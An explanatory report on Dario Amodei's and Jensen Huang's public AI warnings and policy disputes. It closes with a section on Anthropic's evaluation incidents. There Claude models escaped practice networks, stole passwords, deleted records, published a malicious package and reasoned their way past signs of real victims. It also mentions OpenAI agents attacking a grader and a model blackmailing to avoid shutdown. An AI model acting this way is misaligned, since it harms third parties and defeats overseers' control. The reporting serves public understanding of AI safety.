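Nearly all of Amodei's warnings depend on a forecast about what AI will soon be able to do. He expects "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and working much faster than a person. In January he asked readers to imagine 50 million such geniuses appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. He wrote that if progress continued at its current rate, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI beats people at essentially everything. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes the passage in full, including his admission that continued progress "is not certain".

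He gives two reasons. The first is the track record of *scaling laws*, the observation that models improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. The second is a feedback loop in which AI writes much of the code for the next generation of AI, which speeds up that generation's development. In January he thought AI might be one or two years from building its successors by itself. By September he believed AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of this loop.

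In January, Amodei said powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though possibly much further. In June, he said it was likely if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer". He had become more confident, but because he was still counting a year or two ahead, the arrival date was five months later.

### Jobs

Amodei's best-known warning comes from an interview Axios published on 28 May 2025. He said that AI could "wipe out" (Axios' paraphrase) half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The US rate was then a little over 4%. He expected losses in technology, finance, law and consulting, and accused companies and the government of "sugar-coating" what was coming.

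In January, Amodei repeated the figure of half and the range of one to five years, but wrote that AI would "disrupt" the jobs. That is a weaker claim, because a disrupted job may change without disappearing. He also corrected people who thought he was describing the present, and agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. The five years end in May 2030 if counted from the interview, but it isn't clear whether he meant to count them from January instead.

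Amodei's argument starts from farming, which once employed most Americans and now employs very few. As machines took over the work, people moved to factories and later to offices. He thinks they found new work because each machine replaced only a small part of what people can do. He argues that AI would replace a much wider range of mental work at once, and faster, so displaced workers would have fewer other jobs to move to and less time to make the change.

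Amodei accepts the objection that many businesses will be slow to adopt AI. He says this is why he allowed up to five years for the disruption of entry-level jobs, though he expects AI capable of doing most jobs sooner. He is less persuaded by the economists' argument from comparative advantage, which holds that even if AI is better at everything, people can still earn a living from what they are relatively best at. He replies that if AI were thousands of times more productive, the small cost of dealing with a person might outweigh the benefit, and wages could be very low.

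In 2026 Amodei began to sound more hopeful. On 5 May, sitting beside JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon, he cited the Jevons paradox, in which making something more efficient can increase the demand for it. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people can concentrate on the other 10% and produce about ten times as much. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented this as a change of narrative and suggested that Amodei might have changed his mind because of new evidence, or might have found the old message too damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court.

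Amodei's message changed less than the headline suggested. In January he had used the same 90% example to describe a stage that an economy goes through before machines do almost everything, then said he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the old pattern. In May he made the same argument but put the reassuring part first, then warned again that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

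The June essay is also softer. Amodei writes that there is "a decent possibility" of significant and lasting job loss despite everyone's efforts, and that he is not trying to be a "prophet of doom". His September list of risks includes "serious economic disruption" but gives no figure. He seems to have stopped emphasizing the number, but not to have withdrawn it.

### Cyberattacks

Amodei's warning about cyberattacks became sharper over the same months. In January he wrote that people had already used AI to lead cyberattacks, including large ones for state-sponsored espionage, and that he expected this to become the main way to carry them out. But he covered the subject only briefly and was more worried about biological attacks, because he thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people and defenders had some hope of keeping up.

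Anthropic announced Mythos in April. In the June essay, Amodei wrote that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape" and could lead to disruption of finance, critical infrastructure and national security. In his view, it proved "beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of strategic consequence. Because this claim is about an existing model, people can check it now.

### Agents beyond human control

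The cyberattack warning is mostly about people who misuse AI. Amodei also warns that AI agents could do damage that nobody asked for.

In January, Amodei argued that the unpredictability of training was reason enough to worry about AI. He expected some models to turn out strange and some of those to be destructive, and he thought a sufficiently capable destructive model could endanger everyone. He rejected the view that AI will simply follow its training, because developers had already seen models deceive, cheat and, in one experiment, blackmail a fictional employee to avoid a shutdown. He also rejected the view that powerful AI will inevitably seek power and destroy humanity, which he called "a vague conceptual argument" that people mistake for proof.

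By September, Amodei could cite a real incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. A swarm of agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to break into the "grader", the system that scored their performance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) conceded that no one was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but asked what would happen if a later swarm were just as badly behaved but more capable.

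Amodei answered that he worried a swarm like that might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" within six to twelve months. A botnet is a network of secretly infected computers that an attacker can command together. A persistent one would be hard to remove because other infected machines could soon reinfect any that somebody cleaned. He put the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and said it could grow.

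Amodei called this "my worry" and described what a swarm could be capable of if capabilities keep rising quickly and behavior does not improve. The passage is easy to misquote as a prediction that AI will take over the internet by September 2027, but he did not say how likely this was. It is still a startling warning from the head of an AI company, because most governments need more than six months to pass a law.

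### Mass casualties, tyranny and existential risk

Amodei fears biological weapons more than any other way people could misuse AI to kill. Few people today have both the skill to make a biological weapon and the wish to use one. He fears that AI will supply the missing skill by talking an angry amateur through the work step by step. In January he saw "a serious risk of a major attack" over a few years, with casualties potentially in the millions or more, though he thought attacks probably would not begin as soon as they became possible.

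Part of this warning concerned existing models. Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that these models might be doubling or tripling a person's chance of success in several relevant areas. He also discussed a more remote possibility, mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules. They might be indigestible to anything on earth, and in the worst case they could crowd out all other life. He thought an AI far more capable than any existing one might help somebody make them sooner.

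Amodei is also afraid of what governments could do with obedient AI. A dictator now needs soldiers and police, who sometimes refuse orders, but an automated army might never refuse. "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me," he wrote. He named China as the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI, but put AI companies themselves in the next tier of risk. He suggested they could use their products to "brainwash" customers. As Axios noted, he admitted this was an awkward thing for an AI chief executive to say.

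In his January essay, Amodei called uncontrollable AI an "existential danger", and in June he wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble nuclear materials and threaten all of humanity. But he has never treated disaster as the expected result in these essays. In January he thought humanity's odds were good if it acted "decisively and carefully", and he rejected the claim that theory alone shows dangerous misalignment to be inevitable or even probable.

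### Which of the warnings are extreme

The table separates what Amodei predicted from what he thought possible and what he said was already true.

| Warning | Date | Type of claim | Time frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI disrupts half of entry-level white-collar jobs | May 2025, January 2026 | Forecast | One to five years |
| AI is better than people at essentially everything | January 2026 | Forecast, if progress continues at the same rate | A few years at most |
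| AI could help a lone attacker kill millions | January 2026 | Forecast of a serious risk, with some claims about existing models | A few years |
| Frontier models endanger cybersecurity | June 2026 | Claim about existing models | Already true |
| A swarm of agents could take over the internet | September 2026 | Conditional | Six to twelve months |
| Uncontrolled AI threatens humanity | January and June 2026 | Possibility | No firm date |

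Most of these warnings are "extreme" in the sense that the harm would be enormous, but that alone is a weak criticism, because the same is true of an engineer's warning that a dam might fail. It matters more whether Amodei is more confident than his evidence allows, and the warnings differ a lot in this respect. His statements about existential risk are surprisingly cautious. His jobs forecast is bolder, because he attached a large number and a deadline to something that economists find very hard to predict. His boldest claim is probably that superhuman AI "cannot possibly" be more than a few years away. That claim is easier to defend because it is conditional on continued progress, but skeptics doubt that progress will continue.

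Amodei often uses extreme language for claims that are not extreme. He wrote the January essay to "jolt people awake", and spoke of years that would be "impossibly hard". A reader who remembers these phrases but forgets the conditions he attached will think he is predicting catastrophe. Amodei bears some responsibility for that misreading because he wants to alarm people.

### The benefits he expects

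Amodei's hopes for AI are at least as extreme as his fears. He opened the September essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, greatly speed up economic growth and revive democracy. He has a personal reason to hurry, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

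Amodei's hopes and fears both follow from his idea of a country of geniuses. A model that can design a new medicine might also help to design a pathogen, and one that makes companies vastly more productive could leave them needing fewer people. In 2025 he described to Axios a possible future in which cancer is cured, the economy grows at 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". Someone who thinks he overrates the technology should therefore doubt both the cures and the dangers. In the exchange, according to the Journal's sources, the executives asked about his claims for what AI can do as well as its risks.

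### What he asked for

Until 2026, Amodei mostly asked for transparency. Anthropic supported laws in California and New York that make frontier developers disclose their safety practices and tests. Amodei argued that nobody yet knew what the dangers would look like, so detailed rules would waste effort and miss the real problems.

In June Amodei said it was time for binding rules. He wanted them to work like those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which can ground unsafe airplanes. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a certain threshold of computing power. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other dangers worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, or reverse its release. Amodei also wanted safeguards against favoritism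 and arbitrary decisions. Anthropic had good reason to share that concern, because the government forced it to take Fable 5 offline that month.

The call for a slowdown in September was a much bigger change. In January he had described stopping or even substantially slowing AI as "fundamentally untenable", because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped. Eight months later he wrote, in bold type, that "we must slow the pace". His reasons were the OpenAI incident and the acceleration since the summer. He also argued that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He said that there was now plenty to study, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

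The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its training methods as well as its finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.
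3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei insisted that this would not halt training and that progress would "still seem fast". The accord he signed on 29 September includes outside auditors, a weak version of his first step, but does not limit the pace.

Amodei's position on chips concerns Huang most directly. In January he wrote that the United States should "absolutely not" sell chips, chip-making tools or data centers to the Chinese Communist Party, and compared such sales to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He reasoned that China was several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that somebody would probably build the country of geniuses during those years. He also argued that holding autocracies back this way would give democracies time to build powerful AI more carefully. In June he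 asked for wider and tighter export controls, coordinated with allies. The case for giving up those sales becomes much weaker, though, if he is wrong about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The North Korea comparison may well have been among the remarks Huang found extreme, though no source reports this.

### The charge that the warnings serve Anthropic

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", and he has since dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". The charge became more common as Anthropic approached its stock market listing. Two days before the lunch, the Associated Press asked what AI companies had to gain from saying their own products were dangerous. In the story, carried by ABC News as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), analysts and former government evaluators suggest that the companies want public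 favor and a chance to set their own safety rules.

Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, who thought the leading companies were building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason". If they can present themselves as the safest choice, investors and suppliers of chips and computing power, such as Nvidia and Google, will prefer them, and smaller competitors will struggle to grow. Rolfes counts Nvidia among the companies that could profit, which fits oddly with the lunch, where its chief executive complained about the warnings.

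Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a different criticism. She said that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms, such as the use of AI in war, mass surveillance, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centers. This is only partly fair to Amodei, because he built his September essay around a hacking incident, and Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon was about autonomous weapons and surveillance. The criticism is fairer on data centers, since he has said their water use isn't really a problem, and in June he described public hostility to them as largely an outlet for wider economic fears.

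Some critics take the danger seriously but still distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race. It had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown appeals to the leader because it gives rivals less chance to overtake. Amodei lends this suspicion some support by promising in his essay that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage".

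An Anthropic spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which means that it began well before the listing. In the November sequel, Amodei dates his work on AI risks to 2016, five years before Anthropic existed. This is good evidence that he didn't invent the warnings to sell shares, though they could be both sincere and profitable.

Amodei has a better answer to the narrow charge that he wants rules only large companies can afford. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked legislators to spare smaller companies not working at the frontier, and Anthropic pressed for such exemptions in the transparency laws it supported. The computing threshold in the June proposal should have a similar effect. The proposal would still burden a young company trying to catch up with the leaders, and it does not address Rolfes's moat, which depends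 on reputation and needs no law.

Some of his other proposals would cost Anthropic money. He has suggested a "token tax" that would give the government perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model, and he told Axios that the tax was "obviously" not in his economic interest. The filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. His warnings had also damaged his relations with the government, as was clear in June when officials quoted them back at him.

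Amodei's motives are therefore probably mixed, but they don't show whether he is right. His company could profit from a warning that is true, and he could be completely honest yet wrong about the next twelve months. He complained to Axios that people answer his warnings with "You're just hyping it up", and suggested they ask themselves what would follow if the warnings were true.

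## Huang's objections in his own public statements

Nobody has reported the words Huang used in the Roosevelt Room, so his public statements are the best guide to what he disputes. He has flatly denied that AI will cause mass unemployment and rejected predictions that it will end the world. Most of his other objections are to Amodei's policies, motives or tone, and all of these could be right even if Amodei's remaining warnings were true.

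### The 2025 quarrel

The two men first quarreled in public in June 2025, two weeks after Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" in Amodei's predictions. He accepted that AI would affect some workers but expected more job openings as companies became more productive, according to Tech.co's *Nvidia CEO Criticizes Anthropic CEO Over AI Comments*. He also wanted companies to develop AI openly and not "in a dark room", a criticism of Anthropic for keeping its models' parameters private.

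Huang's most serious charge was, as Amodei understood it, that Amodei thinks only he can build AI safely and therefore wants to control the whole industry. Anthropic answered that Amodei had never claimed this and had argued for a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

Amodei responded on 30 July on Alex Kantrowitz's *Big Technology* podcast, saying, "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes an emotional interview in which Amodei also said he got "very angry" when people called him a doomer. He explained that his father's death had taught him the value of faster science. He was also rude about real doomers, and called the argument that nobody can build AI safely "nonsense".

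Nvidia responded in a statement that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation and make AI less safe. Anthropic replied that it still supported export controls on chips, the policy on which the two companies' commercial interests conflicted most directly.

As far as the evidence goes, Amodei was right about the "lie". He is not known to have said that only Anthropic should build AI, and the company was founded on the milder idea that safety-minded developers should be among the leaders. But Huang's interpretation is easy to understand. In the same interview, Amodei said he had left to found Anthropic because he doubted the sincerity of leaders elsewhere, which may well sound as if he trusts only himself.

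Amodei's critics had a stronger case on another point. In 2025 he was angry that people said "he wants to slow things down", but just over a year later he wrote that "we must slow the pace".

### Whether the warnings are scientific

At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2026, Huang returned to the question of why people talk about AI in frightening terms. "What better way to create demand than to create a problem," he said, and asked who would not want a market that was "hysterical about their product". Scribner (2026), in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call*, interprets this as a reference to the cybersecurity business. On that reading, the remark is close to the familiar charge that Anthropic profits from fear, but is not quite an accusation against Amodei.

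On 14 September, Huang was giving an interview at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles when Trump rang and told the audience over the speakerphone that robots would not be taking over. Huang was friendly on the call and promised that "everybody wins in the AI race of America". In the rest of the interview he was more careful than Trump. He called predictions that AI could end the world "not grounded in science", but he also said companies should take whistleblowers' warnings seriously, and that an AI company should pause or pace its work if its people feel it is "out of control". This advice suggests he did not think the warnings were entirely a hoax.

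The best case for Huang's view is that a frontier lab's chief executive uses public trust to spread speculation if he predicts catastrophe without a tested account of how it would happen. People give great weight to what he says about the lab's dangers because they cannot see inside it. Such predictions may frighten people into refusing useful tools and legislators into passing bad laws.

Human extinction can happen only once, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases. Scientists can still test for the steps that would lead to it, such as models deceiving their developers or breaking out of test environments, much as engineers learn from near misses. Huang has addressed this evidence only briefly. "There were incidents, and those incidents, thankfully, did no harm," he said in Scotland in mid-September, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over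 AI safety warnings* (2026). Amodei had said nearly the same about the attack by OpenAI's agents, but he then asked what a more capable swarm would do, a question Huang does not answer in his reported remarks.

Huang's complaint about science fits Coxon, who said humanity had perhaps ten years left, better than Amodei, who rejects the claim that theory proves disaster is likely. It also does not address the warnings about cyberattacks, biological weapons or dictators with automated armies.

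### Safety through openness

On 17 July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. A week later, Huang argued that open models give American developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that he rallied Meta, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI to sign a letter called "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". Like Zuckerberg, he feared that a few gatekeepers would control the technology.

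A good argument for this is that outside researchers can look for faults in an open-weight model without its developer's permission, and an organisation under attack can use one however it needs to. Hugging Face said it had resorted to a Chinese model in July to fight off an autonomous cyberattack because the guardrails on American models got in the way, according to a Fortune headline listed in Kahn (2026), *A FINRA for AI?*. The guardrails had apparently failed to distinguish a defender from an attacker.

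Amodei called open source a "red herring" in the 2025 interview because language models are opaque. A programmer can read ordinary open-source software and see what it will do, but nobody can read a model's billions of numerical parameters that way. That is true, but it answers only part of Huang's case, since outsiders can still run far more experiments on a model when they have its parameters.

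A better reply is that nobody can take back an open-weight model. If researchers discover that a closed model helps people make biological weapons, its developer can block those requests the same day. The developer of an open-weight model can do nothing about copies already downloaded, and users can remove the model's safeguards. On 27 July, Amodei called for mandatory safety testing and for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. He did not ask for a blanket ban on open-weight models, so he and Huang are closer on this issue than the 2025 insults suggest.

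Huang and Amodei still disagree about whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model, and the answer probably depends on the danger. A company can repair faulty software within days of finding the fault, while developing and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes far longer. Huang's argument is therefore strongest for cybersecurity. It also somewhat supports Amodei's warning about cyberattacks, because there would be little point in arming defenders if no attacks were coming.

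### "We don't need any new laws"

The day after Trump's call, Huang and Amodei appeared separately in the same keynote at Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's conference in San Francisco. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, interviewed both. Amodei went first and compared AI to cars, saying that if another carmaker has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes, a company that believes it has the best safety record should still look hard at that record. Huang later told the same audience, "We don't need any new laws. We don't need new regulations." *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes both appearances.

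Huang argued that companies do not have to choose between speed and safety. They can hold a product back until they are confident that the market will accept it, and market forces already push them to do so (Bao 鲍, *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够*). He said that a company that is unsure whether its product works or is safe should not release it (Phoenix 凤凰网, *AI安全之争愈演愈烈，黄仁勋：无需任何新法律*, 2026). In Scotland he added that a model's developer, not the company that made the chips, is responsible for securing it.

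Existing law strengthens this position. Hacking and fraud are already illegal, and a company whose agent wrecks a customer's network can expect to be sued and to lose the customer. Legislators also know less about frontier models than the people building them, and the models change faster than the law. Amodei opposed detailed rules until 2026 for much the same reason.

But markets punish companies for harming their customers much more reliably than for harming strangers. OpenAI's agents attacked outsiders during testing, so "do not release it" would not have helped. A company that holds back a doubtful model may also lose customers to a rival that releases one, which is why Amodei wants the labs to slow down together.

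"No new laws" also rules out some very different bills. Bao lists several that were before Congress at the time:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers of the most advanced systems keep the ability to shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown if a system was getting catastrophically out of control.
- A bill backed by Senator Bernie Sanders would pause work on superintelligence until federal safety rules were ready.
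- The Advanced A.I. Security Readiness Act would have the National Security Agency plan defenses against foreign theft of AI technology.

In his reported argument, Huang does not distinguish between Sanders's pause and an off switch for every frontier model, though someone could think the pause disastrous and still want the off switch.

Existing laws can be harsh, as Anthropic learned from the export controls in June. Technology executives complained that such interventions were improvised, and officials began to consider a more predictable system.

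### The proposed AI watchdog

The new system was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokers pay for it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees it.

Hassabis proposed something similar for AI on 14 July. The leading labs would fund a body whose board included independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. The body would decide which models count as frontier models and test them for dangers, with help from government laboratories on national security. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, at least 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved useful, they could become compulsory for any model distributed in the United States.

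The idea was popular at first. Kahn lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Block's Jack Dorsey among its supporters. Altman called it "thoughtful", Musk thought it a good starting point for discussion, and even Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation. Treasury Secretary Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator reporting to the SEC, and Wiles was reviewing it by 20 July, according to unnamed sources in a Bloomberg report republished by Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

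The critics mainly worried that the labs would be paying their own inspector. FINRA has had this problem. It gave its warning label for high-risk firms to no brokerages in the label's first year, though a consulting firm found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, objected that Hassabis had set out no clear path from voluntary tests to compulsory ones.

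On 17 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk had each lobbied Trump against the proposed private oversight body. Hindustan Times republished the report as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026), and Jeong (정, 2026) summarises it in Korean in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*. The three men reportedly said that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, objected to how it would be made up and run, and preferred to keep the existing rules. The Journal relied on unnamed sources, so its report is weaker evidence of Huang's views than what he said on stage, but the two are consistent.

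The concern is reasonable, because whoever decides what counts as a frontier model and which tests it must pass can delay a newcomer for months, and companies that fund such a body will expect a say in its decisions. Hassabis tried to address this by giving independent experts and the open-source community seats on the board, but that would help only if they could outvote the labs. Musk's part is harder to explain, since he had praised the plan in July. According to Phoenix, he suggested in September that the leading companies test each other's models before release, which would give those companies even more control over testing.

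It is less clear that the three executives killed the plan. Zuckerberg had raised concerns with Trump in the week of 17 August, according to a Politico report cited in Constantin's *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (2026). Officials had meanwhile circulated a draft executive order to create the body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In early September the administration was still considering the FINRA model alongside a voluntary ratings scheme like the film industry's. By 14 September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had been discussing their own standards body, according to Hadas Gold's *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (2026).

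In *젠슨황·저커버그·머스크, 트럼프 설득해 AI규제기구 무산*, Kwon (권, 2026) credits Huang, Zuckerberg and Musk with blocking the regulator. Jeong reports only that the administration did not pursue it after they spoke to Trump. Jeong's wording is safer, because Sacks was also urging Trump to keep regulation to a minimum and Trump needed little persuading. Two weeks after the Journal's report, Trump had the accord in place of the regulator, and it sets up no shared testing body.

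### The lead over China

At Dreamforce, Huang urged the industry to run as fast as it could. Trump stated the usual argument for speed, that slower development would help China, more plainly than Huang did.

A slowdown restrains only the companies that take part, and if powerful AI brings a lasting military advantage, a country that waited might never catch up. Kimi K3 made this argument more persuasive because Moonshot nearly matched American labs that were not holding back. If those labs had paused for a year, Moonshot might have overtaken them.

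Amodei accepts much of this and wants tighter controls on chips in response, while Huang wants to sell them to China. Huang has long argued that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, whereas a ban pushes them to build their own. He may be right in the long run, but his argument sits awkwardly with his talk of a race, because every advanced chip that reaches a Chinese lab also helps it train better models.

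In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a more powerful chip than the H20, for a 25% fee to the government. Chinese regulators then blocked most of the sales, according to The News International. Beijing evidently did not want to depend on Nvidia, which counts against Huang's theory, but the block also meant that the sales helped Chinese labs less than his critics had feared. Some observers suspected that Moonshot had distilled American models or obtained restricted Nvidia chips, but this was only speculation when Kahn reported it.

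In this argument, Huang addresses policy and does not dispute any of Amodei's warnings. AI could be as dangerous as Amodei thinks, and a slowdown could still be a mistake if less careful developers took the lead. Huang objects to a slowdown that companies and the government arrange for the whole industry, but not to every kind of slowdown. At the All-In Summit, he told worried companies to pause.

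### Work

Huang contradicts Amodei most directly on jobs. At Dreamforce, he called the fear that AI will replace human workers on a large scale complete nonsense, if Phoenix's Chinese translation is accurate.

Huang's reasoning has not changed much since 2025. He argues that most businesses have more ideas than people to carry them out. If AI lets each employee do more, a company can take on projects it could not afford before, and it may need to hire people to run them. Amodei agrees that this can happen for a while but doubts that it will last. They disagree about how completely AI will replace human work, and how soon.

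"Nonsense" is too strong a word for a forecast that nobody can yet refute, particularly from Huang, who admitted in 2025 that AI would affect some workers. Huang has also risked less than Amodei, who gave a number and a deadline and will be visibly wrong if his forecast fails.

### Nvidia's interests

Huang has a lot of money at stake. Nvidia's annual revenue rose from $17 billion in 2021 to $215 billion in its last full fiscal year. In the quarter it reported on 26 August 2026, revenue was $96.2 billion, more than double that of a year earlier, and $89 billion of it came from data centers. In *Gang of 3*, Duprey (2026) sets these figures beside Huang's remark to investors that "compute is revenue", meaning that AI companies now earn money from the computing power they buy.

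A slowdown would not necessarily hurt Nvidia immediately. Huang told the same investors that he had supply for only about 70% of what Duprey takes to be current demand, so if some customers cut their orders, others would take the chips. The greater danger is later, because Nvidia has $279 billion in supply obligations, nearly three times its quarterly revenue, and would be in serious trouble if the expected growth did not come.

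Nvidia also has a lot to gain in Washington. Fortune (2025) reported that Huang met separately with Trump and with Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2025, while technology executives were seeking favorable policies, including limited chip sales to China. Trump announced the H200 deal the same month. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the lobbying helped.

All this gives Huang a motive to oppose slowdowns, export controls and anything else that might reduce spending on AI. That motive is a good reason to check his factual claims carefully, especially when he offers no evidence for them. But it cannot show that the claims are false, just as Anthropic's stock market listing cannot show that Amodei's are. The strength of an argument about whether open models help defenders does not depend on whether a chip seller makes it.

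Huang also has commercial reasons to endorse some of Amodei's claims. Nvidia sells chips to OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amodei's forecast of a country of geniuses in a data center is strong advertising for those chips. If Huang cared only about sales, he might welcome Amodei's claims about what AI will be able to do and object only to the talk of danger and restraint. Yet according to the Journal's sources, the executives questioned both. Criticising Anthropic, a customer, also carries some risk, though not much while Nvidia has more orders than it can fill.

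### Where the two men agree

Huang and Amodei both think AI will bring huge benefits, and both want the United States to stay ahead of China. They agree that developers are responsible for their models and should withhold any they do not trust. In 2025 Huang said AI should advance "safely and responsibly", which is consistent with Amodei's views.

They also both signed the accord, so Huang has endorsed internal controls and outside auditors for frontier models, including controls against unintended hacking. He has also moved a little on regulation. Two weeks after he said at Dreamforce that no new laws were needed, he signed the accord, which acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to write its measures into law.

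## What incident reports and safety tests show about the warnings

About two weeks before the lunch, Huang said that the summer's AI incidents had done no harm. That was nearly right, as no injuries or large losses had come to light. But AI agents had taken passwords and private data from organisations unconnected to the agents' tests, and had deleted records at one of them.

The executives in the Roosevelt Room could have known this, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and a British government institute had already published incident reports. The best measurement of how fast AI is improving and the main official warnings about AI-assisted attacks came later, in November and December.

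### Anthropic's four break-ins

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered Hugging Face's live systems. Amodei's September essay centers on this attack. Anthropic then searched its own records for similar incidents. Two days later, its staff found suspicious transcripts and stopped all cybersecurity tests, and by 24 July they had identified three cases among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described them on 30 July. In August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the company found a fourth case in a batch of transcripts that the first search had missed.

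All four happened in "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Claude was told in its prompts that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the firm that built the exercises, had noticed.

| Model | What it did | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered an outside organisation's system after making its own practice target unreachable | Took passwords, changed account settings and read one person's personal information |
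| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, in four separate runs | Took passwords and user data, and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Unauthorized access, which ended when the model concluded that the target was real |

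Some news reports called the victims customers, but Anthropic described them as third parties. The two organisations it had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions. That is more worrying than the size of the losses, because it means the public would not have learned of these cases if Anthropic had not looked for them and chosen to publish.

The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised a real company and carried on, assuming it was part of the exercise. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented it, and it kept going until its computing budget ran out. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* reports that 87% of that version's reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise, and only 1% raised the possibility of an unrelated victim.

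Mythos 5's behavior is the hardest to excuse because, early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026, and never reconsidered.

In July Anthropic largely accepted such statements. It called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because its own prompts had misled the models. It withdrew that interpretation on 9 September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that saw the same computer outputs without the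 earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

Researchers used the same method on the newest model, restarting it from earlier points, and it went on attacking in most of the reruns. This undercut the most encouraging detail in the July report, that the model had stopped by itself.

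Skeptics could doubt this harsher assessment because it appeared three days before Amodei called for a slowdown, and Anthropic used it to argue for "pacing". But it was also embarrassing for a company that markets itself on safety. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could check the analysis, and gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent investigation. It also reported reasons to be less alarmed. In all four cases, a single copy of Claude was working on its assigned task and showed no sign of having a goal of its own. The safeguards on Fable 5, the version for general use, would have blocked the three cases Anthropic had studied closely.

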